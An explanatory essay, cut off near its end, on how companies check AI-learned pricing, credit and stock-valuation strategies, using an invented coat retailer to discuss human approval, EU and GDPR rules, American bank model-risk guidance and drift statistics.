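# Monitoring the strategies that AI derives from business data: who checks them, how, and who answers for the accounts

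## Strategies learned from data, and the people who could check them

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to work out from their own records how to set prices, grant credit, buy stock, trade securities and estimate figures that enter their accounts. Such a system produces a strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the company may meet. A shopkeeper's strategy might include taking 15% off coats if more than 40% of them are still unsold in mid-January. A learned strategy is seldom so simple and may consist of thousands or millions of numerical settings. Even the people who built the system find out what the rule does mainly by feeding it cases and looking at the results. Monitoring means checking repeatedly, once the system is in use, that it still does what it should. Managers, accountants and regulators disagree about who should do this and how, and the question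 is hardest where the system also supplies numbers to the accounts.

### How a system learns a strategy

Take an invented retailer that has 10,000 winter coats in its warehouse on 31 December and ten weeks of winter left. Its records hold a row for each week of earlier winters, with the price, the number of coats sold, the weather and the remaining stock. Someone at the retailer states a goal: as much cash as possible from the coats by the end of the season. A program then fits a forecasting model to the rows. It starts from arbitrary settings, computes the sales that those settings imply for each past week, measures the gap between computed and actual sales, and shifts the settings slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. It repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. The retailer now has an estimate, q(p, x), of how many coats customers will buy per week at price p in situation x.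 One more step turns the forecast into a strategy: in any situation x, charge the price p that gives the highest value of

(p − s) × q(p, x)

where s is the cost of selling one coat. (What the retailer paid for the coats plays no part here, since that money has gone.)

Suppose that s is 5 dollars and that the model predicts weekly sales of 1,000 coats at 75 dollars and 1,200 at 55 dollars. The last step then chooses 75 dollars, which yields 70,000 dollars a week against 60,000. But suppose that customers would actually buy only 400 coats a week at 75 dollars and 1,000 at 55. The true figures are then 28,000 and 50,000 dollars, so the retailer should have charged 55. The error came from the sales forecast, and the last step made no mistake in comparing the prices.

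*Artificial intelligence based decision-making in accounting and auditing* (Lehner, Ittonen and colleagues, 2022), a review of accounting research, stresses that the algorithms learn from the available data without following predefined rules, but work towards goals that people set in advance. People can therefore get the data, the goal or both wrong. The review also describes advanced accounting software as constantly changing its own design through learning. Where that holds, a test that the system passed in spring may no longer apply to the autumn version. Many companies instead keep a model fixed between one training and the next, while the market continues to change. A change in the data or the market that makes a learned strategy fit worse is usually called drift.

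### Reasonable decisions, bad strategy

A decision is one act under the strategy, such as setting the price of one coat or approving one applicant's loan. A strategy can be bad even when each of its decisions looks sound. Suppose a bank's system approves 1,000 loans, each with an estimated 2% chance of default, and every file shows a steady job, low debts and no missed payments. But all 1,000 borrowers work for suppliers of the same car plant. In an ordinary year about 20 of them default, as forecast. If the plant closes, hundreds may. No single file contains an error, so even an excellent reviewer who reads the files one at a time cannot find this shared risk.

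Small errors in the same direction are nearly as hard to see. A purchasing system may pay 2 dollars too much for a part whose price swings by 10 dollars from week to week. Each purchase looks normal, but after 50,000 of them the company has lost 100,000 dollars. Human buyers make mistakes of this size all the time, but ten buyers make different mistakes that partly cancel out, while a single learned rule keeps making the same one.

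The stated goal can also be the problem. If the retailer asks for the most cash this season, a price cut each January may be the right choice for that season, while customers gradually learn to wait for January. And past data can lack the case that matters. A retailer that has never charged less than 70 dollars has no record of what customers do at 55, so the model's figure for 55 is an extrapolation.

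Even a sound lending strategy with a 2% default rate produces 20 bad loans in 1,000, and nobody can tell from one of those loans whether the strategy was sound.

### The coats in the accounts

The retailer uses its price forecast again at the end of the financial year, when it has to value the unsold coats for its accounts. Under IAS 2, the international accounting standard for inventories, a company values stock at the lower of its cost and its net realisable value, which is the expected selling price less the costs of completing and selling it. If the net realisable value is below cost, the company must write the stock down and record the difference as a loss now, before selling it.

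The retailer paid 60 dollars per coat. The system forecasts that the coats will sell at 75 dollars, but the price that would clear the stock by the end of winter is 55 dollars.

| Dollars | With the forecast price | With the true price |
|---|---|---|
| Selling price per coat | 75 | 55 |
| Selling costs per coat | 5 | 5 |
| Net realisable value per coat | 70 | 50 |
| Cost per coat | 60 | 60 |
| Value per coat in the accounts | 60 | 50 |
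| Write-down on 10,000 coats | 0 | 100,000 |

The accounts therefore show stock of 600,000 dollars instead of the correct 500,000, and the year's profit before tax is 100,000 dollars too high. To correct this, an accountant would make a journal entry (a record of one transaction or adjustment) that takes 100,000 dollars off the stock and adds the same amount to expenses. Because the error is that this entry is missing, someone who carefully reviews every entry the system prepares will not find it.

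The write-down per coat is max(0, 60 − (forecast price − 5)), so high and low forecast errors affect the accounts differently. Any forecast of 65 dollars or more gives a write-down of zero, so forecasts of 66 and 90 leave identical accounts, and an optimistic error draws no attention. If the system had erred the other way, forecasting 55 when the true price was 75, it would have produced a needless loss of 100,000 dollars, and somebody in the finance department would surely have asked about it.

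In a company without such a system, one person would normally set the selling price and another would value the stock. A merchandiser prices the coats at 75 dollars. An accountant, looking at recent sales and competitors' prices, arrives at 55 and proposes a write-down, and the managers learn from the proposal that their pricing is off. If each of them overlooks a fall in coat prices one year in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only one year in a hundred. In practice they read the same trade press and talk to each other, so the benefit is smaller. When both figures come from one forecast, the chance of missing the fall is one in ten again. The price list and the accounts then agree even if the forecast is wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that the price is right, and the managers can't discover the error from the accounts.

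### How much companies hand over

The damage from a wrong forecast depends on what the company lets the system do with it. *The Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence in Auditing* (Munoko, Brown-Liburd and Vasarhelyi, 2020) distinguishes three degrees of delegation, which Lehner and colleagues restate for accounting. An assisted system supports a person who decides, as when the retailer's software charts the expected demand and the head of the coat department sets the price. An augmented system handles part of the decision. For example, a lender's software scores an applicant and proposes a credit limit, which a loan officer accepts or changes. An autonomous system selects its own data and carries out the result. An online shop's software might reprice the whole range overnight, with customers the first people to see the new prices.

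In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software company Aptitude Software, draws finer distinctions. He separates analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal entry for a person to approve, and acting autonomously, and he wants different controls for each. These labels describe how people and software divide the work, so one forecast can fall under several of them at once. The coat retailer, for example, may let the system set prices autonomously while an accountant signs off the stock valuation. The valuation then looks merely augmented, though it relies on the same forecast as the prices.

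In 2022, Lehner and colleagues placed autonomous AI in the more distant future. Part of it has since arrived as AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, using other software. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with revenues above 1 billion dollars, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures are probably on the high side, because McKinsey sells advice on AI and respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling".

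Statistical offices have less of a stake in the answer, but they ask about AI of any kind, including a clerk's use of a chatbot to polish a letter.

- In the United States, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found from Census Bureau data that about 18% of businesses use AI. Weighted by employment, the share in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is 32%. From the Bureau's later releases, up to 22 October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated 40.7% for companies with 250 or more employees.
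- In Germany, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), 37% of companies with at least 10 employees use AI, against 26% in 2025. Of these users, 28% apply it to bookkeeping, controlling or financial administration, as Destatis also reports. That comes to roughly one company in ten.
- In France, Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, separate the AI that generates text and images, which 67% of companies with 20 or more employees use, from the predictive kind, which about a third use. Among companies with 1,000 or more employees the predictive share is 60%.

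The French figures are the most relevant because they cover predictive AI, the kind that learns demand from a table of past sales. But the Banque de France survey behind them excludes retail and financial services, where one would first look for prices and credit rules learned from data.

Most of this use still involves people. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of American companies with AI use it solely to augment what workers do, though only about 10% of the businesses in the sample responded. Some finance teams give AI much more of the work. Garner Health, an American healthcare company with close to 750 employees, has four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Its finance chief told CFO Upside that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produces everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close and the reforecast. Nobody can tell from these surveys how many companies,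 like the coat retailer, use one learned forecast for both their prices and their books.

### Kinds of checking, and who could do it

People in this field use "oversight" for at least four activities, which happen at different times and catch different problems. The first is validation. Before the retailer relies on the system, people able to challenge its builders test the design, data and performance, for instance by having it forecast a past winter left out of its training data. Approval applies to a single decision, as when a person consents to the 75-dollar price before it takes effect. Monitoring starts once the system is running and continues for as long as the company uses it. Much of it is outcomes analysis, which compares the system's predictions with what happened, such as a forecast of 1,000 coats a week with sales of 400. In an audit, someone who took no part in the work later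 examines whether the figures or procedures are sound. Auditors depend heavily on records from the other activities. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside that auditors must be able to understand how a company made its financial decisions, whether the right approvals took place and whether the controls worked.

A company that does one of these well can still lack the others. For example, validators who tested the coat system thoroughly in 2024 would not know that a warm winter had ruined prices in 2026.

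The manager who uses the system, here the head of the coat department, knows the trade and sees the prices every day, but may also earn a bonus on sales. Larger companies have a risk function, a group of employees who measure and limit possible losses and do not answer to the managers whose decisions they assess. In banks, this group often includes specialists in testing models. Internal audit checks whether the company's procedures, including those of the risk function, work as the company describes them, and reports to the board of directors. The board oversees the executives and typically approves the accounts. It relies mostly on summaries that those executives prepare, and would be unlikely to learn of a missing write-down on one line of coats.

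The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. An error of 100,000 dollars is material for a small retailer but may be too small for a large chain's auditor to pursue. Munoko and colleagues noted that by 2020 all four of the largest audit firms reported using AI for tasks that included assessing risks and testing transactions. Regulators, such as securities authorities and bank supervisors, can demand documents and impose penalties, but they rarely look at any one company, and often only after something has gone wrong.

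It is thus hard to find a checker who is both independent and close to the decision. The auditor has no stake in the price of coats but arrives after the year has ended, when many coats may already have sold at a loss. Only the head of the coat department would normally see the 75-dollar price before the customers do, and that person has a stake in it.

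## Having a manager approve each decision

Several finance chiefs want someone from the business to approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Kenneth Paqvalén, whose team is only starting to evaluate such tools, told CFO Upside that he would want "a human approval step for AI-prepared journals" before he considered anything more autonomous. Aaron Levine, finance chief of the planning-software company Prophix, already uses agents that gather input from budget holders, help explain variances and update forecasts, but he says in The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?* that "every action still goes through human approval". Both men's companies sell software to finance departments, so they have a reason to sound careful in public.

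### What a manager adds

A manager knows things that never reach the company's records. In TechRadar's *Why human judgement still matters in AI-powered finance*, the chief product officer of Spendesk, another seller of finance software, describes a jump in supplier costs that looks like a contract problem but results from a change of strategy agreed by the leadership. At the coat retailer, the head of the department may have heard that a rival chain is closing and will sell off its stock in January. The sales history doesn't include this, so the forecast stays at 75 dollars. The retailer could add the news to the data, but only after somebody realises that it matters.

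Approval also comes early enough to prevent harm from the decision under review. Once an agent has paid a fraudulent invoice, the money may be gone, and an applicant whom a bank wrongly turned down has probably borrowed elsewhere. Monitoring can reveal such mistakes too, but only after some of them have happened.

The company can also question the approver later. An auditor can ask the accountant why she accepted a price of 55 dollars, whether she knew about the rival's sale, and what evidence she looked at. Levine says human approval keeps the process auditable. Paqvalén expects to answer for wrong numbers himself, because "it's still my name on the financial statements".

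Levine compares AI to a junior staff accountant, whose work also needs review, but an AI agent's reviewer needs more of the reasoning and evidence in writing than the accountant's does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him in conversation. The subordinate also learns the company's expectations from training and colleagues. An AI agent has no such background, and nobody can be sure that talking to it will change what it does next time.

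### An approval step for the coats

A manager's approval means little if the manager could not see the problem or could not have refused. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that twenty researchers wrote after a 2025 seminar, sets out the conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and intervention must be feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues tried out the framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise shows that people can use the framework to find gaps in a design, but not that it reduces errors.

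The coat retailer must first decide what triggers an approval. Journal entries alone are not enough, because the missing write-down on the coats produces no entry. The accountant must approve the stock valuation itself, including lines with a write-down of zero.

Suppose the retailer sells 3,000 products and the accountant has two eight-hour days to check them. She then has about 19 seconds per product, which is barely enough to read the numbers. Alyona Mysko, a former finance chief who now runs the software company Fuelfinance, told The Daily Upside that there is no return in moving from doing every line to checking every line. She recommends clear rules about which exceptions need a person's attention, so that someone who used to check 3,000 rows now checks 10. The coats would probably be among those 10 if the rule picks out products that sell far more slowly than forecast, but not if it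 picks out the largest write-downs.

The accountant now needs the evidence next to the forecast. Companies usually finish their accounts some weeks after the year has ended, and international accounting rules allow them to use sales in those weeks as evidence of what the stock was worth on 31 December. By mid-January she could have this in front of her:

| Item | System's figure | Evidence beside it |
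|---|---|---|
| Coats in stock on 31 December | 10,000 | 10,000 in the warehouse count |
| Weekly sales at 75 dollars | 1,000 | 400 in each of the first two weeks of January |
| Coats left after ten weeks at 75 dollars | 0 | 6,000, if sales stay at 400 a week |
| Selling price for the valuation | 75 dollars | Rival shops charge about 55 dollars for similar coats |
| Write-down | 0 | 100,000 dollars at a price of 55 |

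Any accountant would query the price after seeing this table. If the screen showed only "net realisable value 70 dollars, cost 60 dollars, no write-down", she would most likely approve it. Dean Quiambao of Armanino told CFO Upside that the approver must understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it. Paqvalén wants to trace each output back to the underlying transaction and the accounting rule. Tracing alone would not have been enough for the coats, because the 75 dollars does trace back to the forecast. The accountant also needs something from outside the system to compare it with.

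She must also be able to refuse, and the company has to decide in advance what happens when she does. If her refusal only keeps the books from closing until someone consents, her colleagues will press her to give in. It's better if she can enter 55 dollars herself and the books close on that figure. The person who set up the forecasting system should not also approve the valuation, a separation that Quiambao recommends too. For large or unusual payments, Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, would require human approval or several independent authorisations. But a second signature doesn't always help. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two designated overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other. The retailer could avoid this by having one person confirm the number of coats and another the price.

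The approver then writes down her reasons, because an auditor can learn almost nothing from "Approved, 14 January". She might write "Price reduced from 75 to 55 dollars; January sales 400 a week against a forecast of 1,000; two rivals at 55", which takes perhaps two minutes. The auditor can then check each claim, and the retailer can find out next year whether she was right.

The manager's approval has to cover exactly what she saw. PYMNTS describes human approval as useless if the agent controls what happens afterwards, and reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. Otherwise an agent could get approval to pay a coat supplier 40,000 dollars and then, through an error or because a fraudster had tampered with its instructions, send the money to a different bank account. One remedy is for the payment software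 to keep a copy of the approved details where the agent cannot change it. Just before sending the payment, the software compares the payment with that copy and cancels the approval if anything differs.

The same method works for a stock valuation, even though it has no recipient. The copy would contain the number of coats, the price of 55 dollars, the date and the write-down. If the agent recalculates overnight and gets 58 dollars, it has to ask for approval again.

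### What European law requires

European lawmakers also rely on human oversight, but they seldom require a person to approve each decision. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a lender could probably comply by having trained staff watch a scoring system and step in when something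 looks wrong. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the companies that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to assume that an organisational chart documents their oversight.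 Such a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to review a credit score had the time or the authority to reject it.

Most pricing and bookkeeping falls outside these duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of worked examples, classes a system as high-risk if it scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or a mortgage, even when a credit agency produces the score and a bank uses it. Setting premiums for life and health insurance also counts. Simulations of how customers would react to a price change do not count if they are distinct from the credit assessment, and neither does the valuation of collateral. In hiring, the Commission counts even a system that only recommends candidates, because the recommendations affect which candidates employers see. There is an exception for systems that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision,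 as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These are the Commission's own readings, also set out in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and courts may read the law differently. But a forecast of coat prices, or a stock valuation based on it, seems very unlikely to come under any of the listed uses.

The list follows from the law's purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and rights. The law leaves companies to look after their own money. Each of the bank's 1,000 borrowers who all depend on one car plant has a right to proper oversight of the system that scored them. In the Commission's view, software that tracks the bank's total exposure after it has granted the loans is not high-risk, even though such software might reveal the risk these borrowers share.

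Even for credit and hiring, the duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that systems already in use when the duties start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could avoid the duties for years.

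### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers many credit and hiring decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

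A bank could try to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee click "approve" or "reject" after every score. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out much of this workaround on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data behind her score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld how it weighted each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

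The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score. They could not demand one from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

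So a human signature at the end doesn't prove that a person made the decision. If a loan officer follows the score in 990 of 1,000 cases, a court could well find that she draws strongly on it. But high agreement alone isn't proof, because an officer who examines each file carefully may agree with a good score just as often. The record of reasons would help show whether she examined the files or just followed the score. None of this protects the retailer from its coat forecast, because a price that is the same for every customer is not a decision about any one of them.

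### Sound decisions under an unexamined strategy

Approval corrects one result of a strategy at a time, and the approver may have no say over the strategy itself. Suppose the accountant rightly replaces 75 dollars with 55 in the valuation. The accounts are now correct, but the forecast has not changed, and the shops will go on charging 75 dollars until somebody tells the coat department. Next winter the system may make the same mistake with boots.

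With some strategies, the manager finds nothing to correct because each decision looks sound on its own. This is true of the bank's loans to people who depend on one car plant, and of the parts bought for 2 dollars too much.

Defenders of approval can reply that the company could show approvers totals as well as single cases. The purchasing manager might see the average gap between prices paid and market prices, and the loan officer might see the month's approvals grouped by employer. Suppose chance alone makes a typical purchase differ from the market average by 10 dollars in either direction. If these differences are unrelated, they shift the average of n purchases by only about 10/√n dollars. Over 400 purchases that is 50 cents, so an average overpayment of 2 dollars is easy to see. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to play both parts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrules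 the software on single scans and also reports suspicious patterns, which a safety officer follows on a dashboard. A committee can then restrict the software to certain groups of patients.

Baum and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI agents. Three of the four also worked on the framework by Gaube and colleagues, so they largely share its view and differ in emphasis. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at totals, she may not notice a harmful pattern until the damage has occurred. They would add rules that she sets before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask her.

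Their point about timing also applies to the retailer, whose customers may need several winters to learn to wait for the January price cut. The bank's records, by contrast, may show where each borrower works without showing that all these employers supply the same plant, so no total would reveal the risk. A branch manager who lives in the town would know that they do. The finance chiefs want a person in the process for this kind of knowledge, but she can use it only if someone shows her the whole group of loans and lets her change the lending rule. She would then be monitoring a strategy, and it would matter much less whether she also approved each loan.

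Approving each decision makes most sense when decisions are few and large. The retailer values its stock once or a few times a year, so an accountant can spend an hour checking the valuation of the coats without losing the benefit of the software. Nobody could spend that long on each price at an online shop that reprices 3,000 products every night.

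## Having independent specialists test and watch the system

An online shop that reprices 3,000 products every night may use a single forecasting model for all of them. A specialist can spend three weeks testing that model, whereas a manager checking every price would have only seconds for each. Bank supervisors have long wanted experts who neither built a model nor profit from it to test it before the bank relies on it and to monitor it afterwards.

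The people who built the coat forecast are badly placed to test it, even if they are honest. They chose the training data, and they know that the retailer has never charged less than 70 dollars. If that had struck them as a problem, they would have dealt with it already. Someone new to the model is more likely to ask how it can forecast sales at 55 dollars. The builders may also miss a deadline or lose a bonus if they find that it can't.

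### What American supervisors advise

On 17 April 2026 three American agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve wrote the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It doesn't apply to retailers, but the coat retailer could borrow most of it.

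The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. By this definition, the coat forecast is a model, but the shopkeeper's 15% discount rule and the write-down formula are not. A specialist who tests only models would examine the forecast of 75 dollars but might never look at the formula that turns it into a write-down of zero.

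How closely specialists should examine a model depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, which a bank can measure, for instance, by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. The agencies give no formula for combining exposure and purpose. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Complexity, poor data and doubtful assumptions add to what the agencies call inherent risk, which they assess separately from materiality.

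The retailer's exposure is up to 750,000 dollars, the price of 10,000 coats at 75 dollars each. The purpose of its pricing forecast changed when the accountants began using it to value stock too. The agencies advise companies to consider further analysis and review their existing controls when they put a model to a new use. Had the retailer done so, someone would probably have asked how an optimistic forecast would affect the write-down, which nobody needs to know when the forecast is used only to set prices.

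The central idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. These experts need the knowledge to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings. Few people at a retailer have all three. A colleague of the model's builder understands it but may not want to embarrass a friend. An internal auditor is independent but often can't follow the statistics. A junior analyst in the risk department might understand the model and have no stake in it, but lack the standing to persuade the head of the coat department.

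Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. Models that share data or assumptions may go wrong at the same time. In the retailer's inventory, the entry for the coat forecast would list its owner, its training data and the date of its last test. It would also list the coat department and the finance department as users, so a reader could see that the price list and the accounts both rely on the forecast and are not independent evidence.

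Internal audit separately checks the specialists' work, generally without repeating their tests. Auditors might pick five models from the inventory, read the reports to see whether the tests were rigorous, and find out whether anyone fixed the faults.

Many companies buy their models, and the seller may refuse to hand over the code, the data or the method. The agencies still advise a bank to learn what it can about the design and the development data, and to compare the model's output with real results. The retailer could check a rented forecast this way by recording its predictions each Monday and the actual sales each Sunday. In September 2026 the agencies also proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on all suppliers. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies believe the detailed examples in the 2023 guidance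 had turned into checklists, and that they would now defer more to each bank's own assessment of its risks.

### Testing the coat forecast

The specialists begin validation by checking conceptual soundness, which means whether the design, the assumptions and the choice of data make sense for the task. They can examine the theory behind a simple model, but for one with millions of numerical settings, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept more practical methods, such as measuring which inputs most affect the output or comparing the model with another one. The retailer's specialists might build a crude forecast of their own from last winter's sales and this winter's competitor prices. If it predicts sales of 450 coats a week at 75 dollars and the system predicts 1,000, the system's builders have to explain the difference.

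The specialists also test the forecast on data that the builders did not use to train it. They could hold back random weeks from all the earlier winters, which statisticians call an out-of-sample test, or hold back the entire latest winter, which is an out-of-time test. The out-of-time test is usually harder to pass. If the specialists remove one week of January 2025, the model is still trained on the weeks before and after it, which had much the same weather and fashions. But the retailer will use the forecast in a winter that is missing from its training data. Neither test can show what customers do at 55 dollars, so the retailer would have to try that price in some of its shops.

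Once the system is running, the specialists compare its predictions with what happened. Coat sales figures are available within a week, but a bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default. If the errors stay outside a range the bank set in advance, the specialists may recommend refitting the model to newer data or rebuilding it. They may also add an "overlay", a manual correction to the output, such as taking 20 dollars off every forecast coat price until the new version is ready.

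A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete. The agencies then advise the bank to tell the people involved about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or watch it more closely. For the retailer, this could mean letting the new system price scarves for a month before it prices coats.

### Two monitoring calculations

Specialists who monitor a model look for drift in the data that describe the market, and for errors in the forecasts themselves. A common measure of drift in data is the population stability index. It compares the share of cases that fell into each of several bands in the past with the share that falls there now:

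index = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose the specialists sort rival shops' coats into four price bands, each of which held a quarter of the coats in earlier winters. This January, the cheaper bands hold a larger share.

| Rivals' price | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 dollars | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
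| 60 to 75 dollars | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| 75 to 90 dollars | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Above 90 dollars | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

No contribution can be negative, because the two factors always have the same sign. The index is therefore zero if nothing has moved and grows with every shift.

Credit-scoring specialists usually treat a value below 0.10 as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a change worth investigating, and anything higher as a major shift. Some set the upper threshold at 0.20, which would move the coats from the middle group to the top one. These thresholds are rules of thumb and don't account for the number of observations. If the market has not changed and the expected shares are known precisely, chance alone gives an average index of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of observations). With only 20 rival coats,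 that average is 3/20, or 0.15, which is high enough to count as worth investigating, and chance produces a value of 0.23 or more about one time in four. With 1,000 rival coats, the average is 0.003, so even an index of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change, though the usual thresholds would class it as stable.

The index doesn't show whether rivals' prices have risen or fallen. If the shares were reversed, with 40% of rivals' coats in the most expensive band, it would still be 0.23, although the retailer would then have reason to raise its price. The index also doesn't measure demand, so it would be zero if customers lost interest in coats while rivals' prices stayed the same.

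To check whether a forecasting system's ranges are accurate, the specialists need the actual sales figures. Many systems can give a range as well as a single number, such as a 90% chance that next week's sales will be between 800 and 1,200 coats. If a system gives 90% ranges for 100 products and they are accurate, sales of about 10 products should fall outside their ranges. If the misses are independent of each other, their standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Nineteen misses would therefore be three standard deviations above the expected number, and an accurate system would have 19 or more in only about one of every 200 checks.

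But the misses are seldom independent. A warm week hurts sales of coats, gloves and boots together. If the correlation between any two products' misses is just 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 10, and 19 misses in one week is not unusual, so the specialists would need to look at many weeks before they blamed the model. The direction of the misses is also useful, since 17 forecasts that were too high and two that were too low suggest a fault that the retailer can correct.

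A low number of misses doesn't prove that a system forecasts well. The coats, with 400 sold against a forecast of 800 to 1,200, count as one miss, and so would gloves with the same forecast and 799 sold. A system can pass with nine small misses and one as large as the coats. The specialists should therefore also add up the errors in dollars. They should check the width of the ranges too, because a system that forecasts between 0 and 5,000 coats every week will almost never miss.

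### When people know about a fault and leave it

Employees at Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades with computer models, had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023, according to an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in January 2025. Too many employees could alter the settings of models already in use. One of them changed more than a dozen models without authorisation, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. Prosecutors later charged the employee with fraud, alleging that he had made the changes to increase his pay.

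Testing before use would not have prevented this, because the version that traded was no longer the one that had passed the tests. A nightly comparison of the running settings with the approved ones would probably have revealed the changes at once. The employees who saw the weakness had the expertise that effective challenge requires, but for four years nobody with enough authority acted on what they knew. Although a single settled case can't show how common this is, it does show that a company gains little from finding a fault unless a named person has to fix it by a set date.

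Supervisors have had the same trouble. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* covers an October 2026 speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. She said that supervisors had known of Silicon Valley Bank's main risks at least nine months before it failed in 2023. They had made 54 formal findings against the bank from 2019 onwards, none of them about those risks.

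### A lighter American text and a broader British one

The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, already included effective challenge, validation and the inventory. It advised banks to review each model at least once a year and generally to have it validated by people who neither developed nor used it. In the new text, the frequency of review depends on the model, and the agencies hold that the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on reporting lines. They still ask for "sufficient independence", but a bank can now argue more easily that two members of the same team may check each other's work.

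The legal status of the guidance has changed more than its method. The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. The 2026 guidance is explicitly not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds no inventory of models would thus have to show that its absence endangers the bank.

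The Bank of England's SS1/23, a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024, goes further in several respects. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

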